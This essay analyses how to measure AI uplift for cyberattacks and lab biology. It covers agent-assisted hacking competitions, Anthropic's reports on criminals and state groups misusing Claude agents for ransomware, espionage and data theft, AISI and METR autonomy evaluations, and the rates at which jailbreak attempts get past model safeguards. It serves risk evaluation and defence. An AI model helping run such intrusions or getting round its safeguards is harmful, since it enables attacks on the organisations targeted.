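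| Framework | Model | Challenges solved | Points (of 7,700) | Place among human teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 4,900 | 2nd |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 4,600 | 3rd |
| Commercial security agent | Opus 4.1 | 10 | 4,300 | 5th |
| Commercial security agent | Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 1,100 | – |
| Cybench, built for these competitions | Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | – | – |

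The best agent ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model usage. However, it was the best of twelve agents, which solved an average of 5.6 challenges each, and every agent had up to three attempts at each challenge. Elicitation mattered a great deal, since Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 challenges with one framework and 3 with another.

The study doesn't measure uplift because the human scoreboard can't serve as a no-AI comparison group. The 41 participants had the assistant, and the other competitors may have used AI of their own. The study does show that an agent could beat most of the human teams, even though many of their members had access to the same models.

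#### Were poor prompts to blame?

Tang and colleagues conclude that people's prompts often limited their results more than the models' reasoning did. Participants with high AI expertise succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to the assistant, compared with 27% for the rest. But the researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, so the high-expertise group also had more practice at security challenges, which could explain part of the gap.

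Participants most often pasted in the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". The agents started with much the same information, but they ran their own commands and read the results, while participants usually ran the suggested commands themselves and pasted back the output. Participants typically did so within 23 seconds and rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. Working through a chat window may therefore have held them back as much as the wording of their prompts did.

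Some of the weakest teams repeatedly asked for a complete solution in the same conversation. This worked 13% of the time, about half the usual rate for novices. The attempts weren't independent, because earlier failures remained in the model's context. Teams probably also repeated the request most on the hardest challenges, so the repetition may not have caused the low success rate.

One participant with no experience of the subject used the assistant differently, asking it for explanations and applying them to later tasks. This person solved several challenges and finished second among those with no experience. Tang and colleagues also report that 64% of people with low security expertise but high AI expertise reached middling or high scores. However, group sizes elsewhere in the paper imply that this group had only three people, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

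#### Adding a person to the best agent

The developers of the best agent later had it retry the five challenges it had failed, this time watching it work and occasionally helping. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough for first place. On one of them, someone with relevant experience steered it away from an approach that couldn't work, supplied a file it had been unable to download and suggested that it look more widely.

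This is fairly good evidence that a little expert help can get an agent out of a dead end, although some of the 800 extra points may have come from the extra attempt. A novice might not have recognised the dead end.

### Teams that chose how much to delegate

*AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared teams in a 2025 student competition that required everyone to use language models. Teams had ten days for 16 challenges and could steer a model themselves, build an agent that worked alone, or combine the two.

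| Approach | Teams | Average solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-steered | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Autonomous | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The paper's counts for individual challenges give an average of 3.2 for the human-steered teams rather than 2.7, but the order stays the same. The best human-steered team solved more challenges than either autonomous team.

Xi and colleagues warn against concluding that autonomy caused the higher scores, because teams that can build an agent probably have more security experience and engineering skill. Teams also had an incentive to build one, because autonomous or customised systems could earn a bonus of up to 25%.

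A second selection problem is that the table includes only the 22 of 38 participating teams that solved at least one challenge and submitted valid records. If four teams had tried the autonomous approach and solved nothing, they would be missing from the table, and including them would lower the average for that approach from 5.5 to 1.8. Some of the missing teams presumably steered a model themselves, so including every team would lower the average for human-steered teams too.

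The label "human-steered" also often overstates the person's role. In 29 of 48 conversations from these teams, the person left the thinking to the model and mainly asked for solutions, usually in fewer than two rounds. (A language model assigned these labels, and human reviewers agreed with 12 of the 15 they checked.) In one supposedly autonomous entry, by contrast, the organisers found that a person had told the agent how to solve the challenge. They could exclude the entry because they required complete logs; with only a scoreboard, they would have credited the solution to the agent.

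### Did weaker teams gain the most or the least?

Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, has much more data. Its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (2026) covers NeuroGrid, a three-day competition in November 2025 with 36 challenges. About 73% of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. People oversaw the agents, so NeuroGrid had no agent-alone arm.

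Teams chose which side to enter, although the report calls this a controlled comparison. Self-selection could therefore produce the whole gap even if AI made no difference. Suppose 75% of keen teams and 35% of casual teams solve at least one challenge, whatever tools they use. The success rate would then be 73% in a field with 95% keen teams and 46% in a field with 28% keen teams. The real fields probably didn't differ that much, but setting up an agent takes some effort, which may have put off casual entrants.

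News reports reached opposite conclusions about the event because they used different measures. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams, whereas Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, emphasises that weaker teams with AI were slower. Both findings are consistent with Hack The Box's figures.

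| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to without | Speed with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

As team performance rises, the AI teams' advantage in solve rate shrinks, but their advantage in speed grows. Hack The Box adds in its press release that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than those without it. As in RAND's trial, the speed figures leave out failures, so they can hide part of the benefit to weak teams. For misuse, solve rate is usually the more important measure because a break-in can do harm even if it is slow. Speed matters more when defenders have time to respond.

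Even the claim about solve rates depends on using ratios. Suppose AI raises weak teams' solve rate from 2% to 6% and strong teams' from 50% to 85%. The weak teams' rate triples and the strong teams' grows by a factor of only 1.7, but the strong teams gain 35 percentage points and the weak teams gain 4. Strong teams that already solve half the challenges can at most double their rate.

Another limitation is that Hack The Box grouped teams by their final ranking, which AI may have changed, rather than by their skill before the event. A weak team that AI lifted into the top 10% would count as strong. To find out whether less skilled people gain more, organisers would need to test everyone's skill beforehand.

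#### How the averages affect the headline

Two of the headline figures also depend on how Hack The Box averaged the results. It calculated the ratio of solve rates for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly anyone solved. For example, if 60% of AI-assisted teams solve one challenge and 5% solve another, compared with 50% and 1% of other teams, the ratios are 1.2 and 5. Their average is 3.1, although the AI-assisted teams solved only about 1.3 times as many challenges per team.

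Teams that solved at least one challenge had average solve rates of 27% with AI and 16% without. Counting the teams that solved nothing lowers these to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7 rather than 3.2. The press release describes the 16% as the rate for "top" human-only teams, but in the report it covers every human-only team that solved at least one challenge.

The overall speed figure uses the median, while Help Net Security reports that AI-assisted teams were slightly slower on average. Both can be true if a few AI-assisted teams took much longer than the rest, perhaps because their agents got stuck. For example, if three teams without AI take 2, 3 and 4 hours, and three with AI take 1, 2 and 8, the AI teams have the lower median but the higher average.

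Hack The Box's commercial interest is no reason to doubt its counts of solved challenges, but its advice is less well supported. It recommends training staff in both security and the use of agents, but the NeuroGrid competition didn't test whether training helps. It also warns that AI lets beginners produce more without learning, but nobody tested the competitors without AI afterwards.

#### Agents among the leading teams

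Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* describes the company's 2026 competition for corporate security teams. Agents had their own accounts in 54 teams, including 17 of the top 25 and 33 of the top 100. Hack The Box acknowledges that this doesn't show agents caused the better results. Strong teams may adopt new tools earlier, or large teams may be better at competing and more likely to include someone who can set up an agent.

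The agent accounts submitted 4.2% of the correct answers. This share is a poor measure of how much work AI did, because a person could use a chatbot or an agent to find an answer and then submit it from their own account.

Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help. If that is generally true, simple comparisons of teams with and without agents will exaggerate the benefit of agents. One 2026 competition used separate scoreboards, as dax describes in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (2026). These make the two groups easier to tell apart but don't make them comparable. Organisers could find teams willing to compete either with or without agents, then randomly assign each team to one condition. The result would apply only to such teams, but it would be much stronger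 evidence than rankings.

### Reports of real attacks

Competitions don't show whether criminals use agents or what they use them for, but Anthropic publishes accounts of misuse it has detected and stopped. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month. The agent carried out much of the work and made tactical decisions. But Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, and the criminal gave the agent detailed instructions, so the case is weak evidence about novices.

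Two other cases in the report seem to involve people with little skill. A seller in Britain used Claude to develop ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and offered it for $400 to $1,200. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Anthropic thinks neither the seller nor the workers could have done the technical work without AI.

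Anthropic presumably inferred the British seller's low skill largely from their requests, some of which were very basic. That is reasonable evidence, but people also ask for help with things they can do themselves. The same report describes a Russian-speaking developer who understood the technology well and still relied heavily on Claude to write malicious software. To know how much Claude helped the British seller, we would need to know what they would have done without it. They might have given up, paid a programmer or resold somebody else's product.

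The North Korean workers can at least be compared with their predecessors, whom the regime trained for years. The current workers' apparent lack of skill suggests that AI has replaced some of that training. Nobody has tested whether they could do a simpler version of the job without AI, or counted how many others used AI and still failed to get hired.

#### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a much more capable group. A summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, says that a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) adds that only some of the intrusions succeeded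 and that Anthropic considered the operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated.

The 80% to 90% figure describes how the group divided the work between humans and AI, but it doesn't measure how much the few human decisions affected the result. There is no comparison with the same group working without an agent, which would show whether AI made new attacks possible or mainly saved labour. There is also no comparison with novices using the same agent, which would show whether the group's expertise mattered.

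#### Newer cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, agents did much of the work themselves, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

| Operators | What is known of their skill | What the AI did | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian espionage group | Methods consistent with a state-backed group | Automated much of the operation, while people mainly refined the instructions | The same group without agents |
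| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Both studied computing, and one had interned at a security company | Ran several projects in parallel, some while the operators were away | Students without security training, using the same agents |
| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Mixed, and some may not have understood the systems they entered | Did nearly all the work in one theft affecting about 200 organisations | The same people with their older tools |
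| A lone French-speaking activist | Unclear, though the activist built custom tools | Helped write tools, looked for weaknesses and checked findings | The activist without agents, and a complete novice with them |

Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases better support the narrower claim that one person or a small group can now run an operation that would once have needed a larger team. They don't show that somebody with no training could do the same. The students were not beginners, and the activist may not have been one either. The ShinyHunters cases come closest to showing this, since Anthropic thinks operators often gave the AI a general goal and left the details to it. Even there, the affiliates may have known which targets were worth attacking and how to sell what they stole.

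Anthropic says that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It can also report only what it detects on its own services. The reports are therefore unlikely to include novices who failed unnoticed, or skilled attackers who avoided detection or used another company's model. If three novices carried out serious attacks, the published cases could look the same whether three or three thousand had tried. The reports show that such attacks happen, but can't be used to estimate a novice's chance of success. Only one case, which involved illicitly copying a model's abilities, concerned Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, so the cases may also understate what attackers could do with stronger models.

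In the 2026 report, Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it. This is the right comparison, but investigators only observe the attack with AI and have to estimate the harm without it. The attacker's earlier record can help, although targets, defences and the attacker's skills may have changed since.

Anthropic could use its logs to learn more about what the operator contributed. Researchers could give the operator's messages to an agent attacking a simulated network, then run the same agent with only a general goal. If both runs got equally far, the operator's guidance probably added little to that part of the attack. If only the first succeeded, the messages would show what the operator knew that a novice might not. Neither run would show what the same person could have done without an agent.

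## Autonomy evaluations as the agent-alone comparison

An autonomy evaluation tests what an AI system can complete without human help. It is an agent-alone arm that researchers run by itself, so it gives A, the agent's success rate, but no scores for novices or experts. AI developers and government institutes often publish such results, and it is tempting to subtract one from a novice trial's result to get the human contribution. That only works if the two studies match in several ways:

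| What must match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The agent gets a shortened version of the novices' task. |
| Scoring | One study counts finished attacks and the other counts completed steps. |
| Tools | The agent has security software that the novices' version lacks. |
| Budget | The agent can run for days, while novices have an afternoon. |
| Starting access | The agent starts inside the network and the novices start outside it. |
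| Safeguards | The agent runs without refusals, while novices use the public product. |
| Human help | An engineer restarts the agent, but nobody helps the novices. |

Some of these differences have a large effect. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes an April 2026 test on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model finished 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so its score is 30% by completed attempts or 69% by average steps completed. It was still making progress as it approached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so a higher limit would probably have raised both figures.

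The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports a test of 18 models by the consultancy Booz Allen. Claude Mythos took control of a network on every attempt when it started with an employee's stolen login. Several other models also did well with the login, but only Mythos got in without one. As the headline suggests, adding one inexpensive tool disrupted the ranking.

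Suppose novices using the public version of an agent, starting without a login, succeed 40% of the time. A published evaluation reports that the same agent alone succeeds 90% of the time, with safeguards off and a login supplied. If the agent alone would succeed only 35% of the time under the novices' conditions, the novices added 5 percentage points, whereas a comparison with the published figure would put their contribution at −50.

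### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of autonomy. It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) explains the calculation, which at that point used about 230 tasks, mostly in software:

1. Skilled people do a task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates the length.
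2. The model attempts each task, usually eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, take a model with a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. It should succeed at about 82% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, is only about 1.2 hours. A long 50% horizon can therefore go with frequent failures on much shorter work.

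In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

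Models are also improving at tasks that are harder to score, but they do less well on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

#### How precise is it?

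The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks, that the human completion times for many of those were guesses, and that the best models were close to solving every task. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which should help with the last problem.

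The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people differ from one another, horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

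The choice of curve can have odd effects. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises its predicted success rate on long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

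Horizons may also be much longer on benchmark tasks than on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates derived from benchmark scores with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies probably measured success differently, so I doubt that benchmark error explains the whole gap.

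### What expert hours mean for a novice

A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that an agent can work unsupervised for 27 hours, since agents usually finish tasks much faster than people. It also doesn't mean that a novice with the agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes an expert 27 hours, because METR's calculation includes no novices.

Expert hours don't convert to novice hours at a fixed rate. A job that takes a security specialist a day might take a novice months, or the novice might never finish it. An agent that does the job saves the specialist a day but may give the novice something they could not have produced alone. The novice benefits only if they can get the agent to do the job, which a time horizon does not measure.

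Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on each of two tasks that take an expert eight hours. The first is to write a program that can be checked with tests, so a novice can see when the agent has failed and have it try again. The second is to write a plan that only a specialist can judge, so the novice will get a good plan about half the time but won't be able to tell when. METR's method treats the two tasks as equally long, but the agent is far more useful to the novice on the first.

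METR's skilled participants aren't quite an expert arm either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that people generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, which makes the comparison fairer than many. But the task lengths come only from people who succeeded. If three out of ten people finish a task in about eight hours and the rest fail, it counts as an eight-hour task, and an agent that succeeds at it half the time has a higher success rate than the people did. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%.

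METR thinks an opposite bias probably makes its human times too long, because its participants know less about the background to a task than someone who does similar work every day. METR could test what novices can do by having a small group of them use an agent on some of the same tasks. This would need only one new arm, because the tasks, scoring and agent-alone results already exist.

### A simulated network that agents broke into alone

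Measures of autonomy say more about misuse when the task is itself an attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, and gives these results:

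| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 100%, so the agent is reliable on this network. AISI did not show until April that a model could take over its small, weakly defended network.

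However, AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI intended. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, the result therefore doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company.

The absence of defenders may matter most. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses. But on evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's results, because a network can follow good security practice and still be easier to attack than a fully hardened one.

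To repeat the attack on a real company, a novice would have to supply what AISI supplied: a model willing to do it, a target, some initial access, and a goal. They would also face defenders and have to know what to do with whatever they found. None of this necessarily requires hacking skill, but much of it requires some knowledge of crime or of the target.

A novice trial on Zero Energy under AISI's conditions could not show that people improve the success rate, because the agent already succeeds every time. A trial with the public version could still show how often safeguards and novices' mistakes prevent success.

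### When the agent alone does as well as the pair

Suppose a well-matched study finds that novices with an agent and the agent alone each succeed 90% of the time. Skill then no longer limits who can do the task. The risk depends instead on how many people want to do it, whether they can get the model and whether its safeguards stop them, as well as on money, the choice of target and any physical work.

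These factors multiply. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack that needs no physical work, and can afford it. Of these, 80% can get a capable agent, 10% of those get past its safeguards, and half of those who get past them choose a workable target and goal. If the agent then succeeds 90% of the time, there will be 36 successful attacks. Improving the agent until it never fails would raise this to 40. Weakening the safeguards instead, so that half the people with an agent get past them, would raise it to 180.

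If an attack costs about as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, the price is unlikely to stop many people, but safeguards could stop more. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving disallowed cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. But getting one request answered does not complete an attack, and repeated attempts may attract attention. OpenAI has also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it flags as potentially high risk.

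A company can't close the account of somebody who has downloaded a model and runs it themselves. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as the most capable models released four months earlier. At least for tasks of that kind, a similar ability may therefore become available without a company's safeguards after only a few months. The delay might be longer for a network like Zero Energy.

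Society can also intervene when the work is physical. Righetti and colleagues argue that as agents make digital safeguards easier to get around, it becomes more important to screen orders for synthetic DNA and oversee laboratories that work for remote customers.

### Could autonomy tests replace novice trials?

If agents do most of the work, there is a good case for testing them alone, without novices. Autonomy tests can be faster. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its public release, and published the results on 1 December. RAND's cyber trial ran for about five months, and at the current rate METR's time horizons more than double in that time. An autonomy test also avoids giving dozens of people access to a model without safeguards.

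A high score is a fairly strong warning because, as RAND's researchers argued, a novice may be able to copy a plain instruction that worked. A company probably shouldn't wait for a trial to confirm this before strengthening its safeguards.

A low agent-alone score is much less reassuring, because a person may supply what the agent lacks, perhaps by restarting it or fetching a missing file. The score is therefore not an upper limit on what novices can do with the agent.

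Novices may also do worse than the agent alone, because the agent may refuse their requests, or they may ask for the wrong thing or believe a false claim that the task succeeded. An autonomy test without safeguards usually avoids these problems, because researchers choose a clear goal and check the result.

Most novice trials share part of this weakness. RAND told its participants what to look for in each challenge, and Active Site told its participants what to produce, so neither trial tested whether novices could choose a sensible goal. Researchers could instead give participants a broad aim, such as obtaining something valuable from a practice company, and let them decide what to pursue. An agent might also help them choose, but METR's November results suggest that judgement is still one of the models' weaker areas.

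The two methods are therefore more useful in sequence. Researchers could first run the agent alone, with safeguards on and then off. If it succeeds only with safeguards off, a small trial could test whether novices can get past them. If it fails either way, a novice trial is worth running when people could plausibly do what the agent can't, such as handling equipment or supplying information it can't find.

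### When an agent decides and a person acts

Laboratory work requires a person to do physical tasks, so an ordinary agent-alone arm is impossible for much of biology. Researchers can approximate one by having the agent make the decisions and a person carry them out.

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a study of this kind, run with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio. GPT-5 tried to improve a standard, harmless procedure for putting DNA into bacteria so that they copy it. In each of five rounds, the model proposed eight to ten changes to one part of the procedure, and scientists tested them and gave the best results back to the model. The prompts were fixed, and the scientists asked clarifying questions but contributed no ideas. The model also proposed 13 changes to a second part of the procedure in a single round.

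The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the original procedure from the same amount of DNA. This shows that the model could find a large improvement when skilled people did the work. No group worked without the model, so the scientists might have found one themselves.

The scientists' expertise probably still mattered. They designed the experiment, chose what to measure, and repeated the most promising results. When they retested the top eight variants of the first part, many showed smaller effects. A novice might have trusted the first results, which came from a single measurement of each variant.

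#### Skilled and unskilled hands

Studies of novices could add two arms based on this arrangement, one with trained laboratory workers and one with novices. In both, the agent decides what to do next and the person follows its instructions. The person may ask what an instruction means and must report what they see, but doesn't choose between options or correct the plan.

Here are some invented success rates for a laboratory task:

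| Who decides | Who does the physical work | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Novice, with only the internet | Novice | 10% |
| Novice, with the agent's help | Novice | 20% |
| Agent | Novice | 30% |
| Agent | Trained laboratory worker | 70% |

Replacing unskilled hands with skilled ones adds 40 points, so manual skill is the main obstacle in this example. Letting the agent make all the decisions instead of the novices adds only 10 points. If the third row were 65% instead, manual skill would hardly matter, and the novices' own decisions would be lowering their result by 45 points.

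Active Site's novices fit the second row because they decided for themselves how to use the advice they got, although it came from a chatbot rather than an agent. OpenAI's study fits the fourth row. Neither study tested the arrangement in the third row, which matters most if someone with no training can simply follow an agent's instructions.

Trained workers understand short instructions that confuse novices, so in a comparison of the two groups, the agent should be told whom it is directing and allowed to explain more. Trained workers may also correct a bad instruction out of habit, which researchers could check by filming the work and comparing it with the agent's instructions.

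OpenAI also tested a laboratory robot on one of the model's early improvements. The robot measured a 2.13-fold gain over the standard procedure, close to the 2.39-fold gain that people measured, but it produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as they did. A less skilled operator may therefore be able to identify the better method yet produce far less material. An uplift study of physical work should report both the relative gain and the absolute amount produced.

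### Thresholds in companies' safety frameworks

AI companies use these results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. Some thresholds concern how much a model helps novices, and others concern what it can do alone.

An agent-alone arm can test whether a model meets either of the two criteria for the Critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first is that the model can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

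The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has a High threshold in biology for meaningful help, measured against the tools available in 2021, to novices with a basic technical background. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons also concerns people with basic technical training, and its 2025 policy has another threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had separate cybersecurity levels for enabling an amateur to carry out a severe attack and for automating attacks on poorly secured organisations.

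| Threshold | Main comparison needed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Agent-alone |
| OpenAI, High biology (2025) | Novice-plus-agent against novices with 2021 tools |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Novice-plus-agent against internet-only |
| Anthropic, AI research (2025) | Agent-alone against entry-level researchers |
| Google DeepMind, helping amateurs attack (2024) | Novice-plus-agent against internet-only |
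| Google DeepMind, automating attacks (2024) | Agent-alone |

According to Constantin, AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. Treating them as Critical is a sensible precaution, but one simulated network without defenders is weaker evidence than the threshold's wording seems to require, especially for "many" real systems. OpenAI was more cautious in its earlier statement about GPT-6 Astra, saying only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and a company can reasonably act on that before it has proof.

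The novice thresholds are harder to test because "meaningful" help has no numerical definition. Unless the company sets a limit before the trial, a rise from 10% to 20% could pass or fail depending on who interprets the result. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases go unnoticed because the baseline rises with them. But nobody can give a control group the web exactly as it was in 2021, so some of that comparison must be estimated.

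An agent can also give novices the help that a novice threshold describes without teaching them anything, if it can complete a dangerous task alone and a novice can start it. Cases in which a novice carries out an agent's instructions in a laboratory are harder to classify. A company that counts the novice's work as human intervention could conclude that the agent isn't autonomous, even if the novice made none of the decisions. The company would then need to test the novice threshold with the agent directing the novices, because a trial in which novices only ask for advice could miss the danger.
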